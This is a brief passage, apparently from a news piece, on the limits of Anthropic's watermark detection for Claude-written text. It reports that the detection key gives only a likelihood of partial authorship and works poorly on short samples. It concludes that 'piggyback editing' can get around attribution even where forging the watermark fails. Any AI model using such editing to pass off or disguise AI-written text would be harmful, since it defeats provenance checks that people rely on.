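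Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text, and that detection works poorly on short samples. A positive result therefore doesn't show that Claude wrote the whole text, so piggyback editing remains possible even if learned forgery fails against these watermarks.
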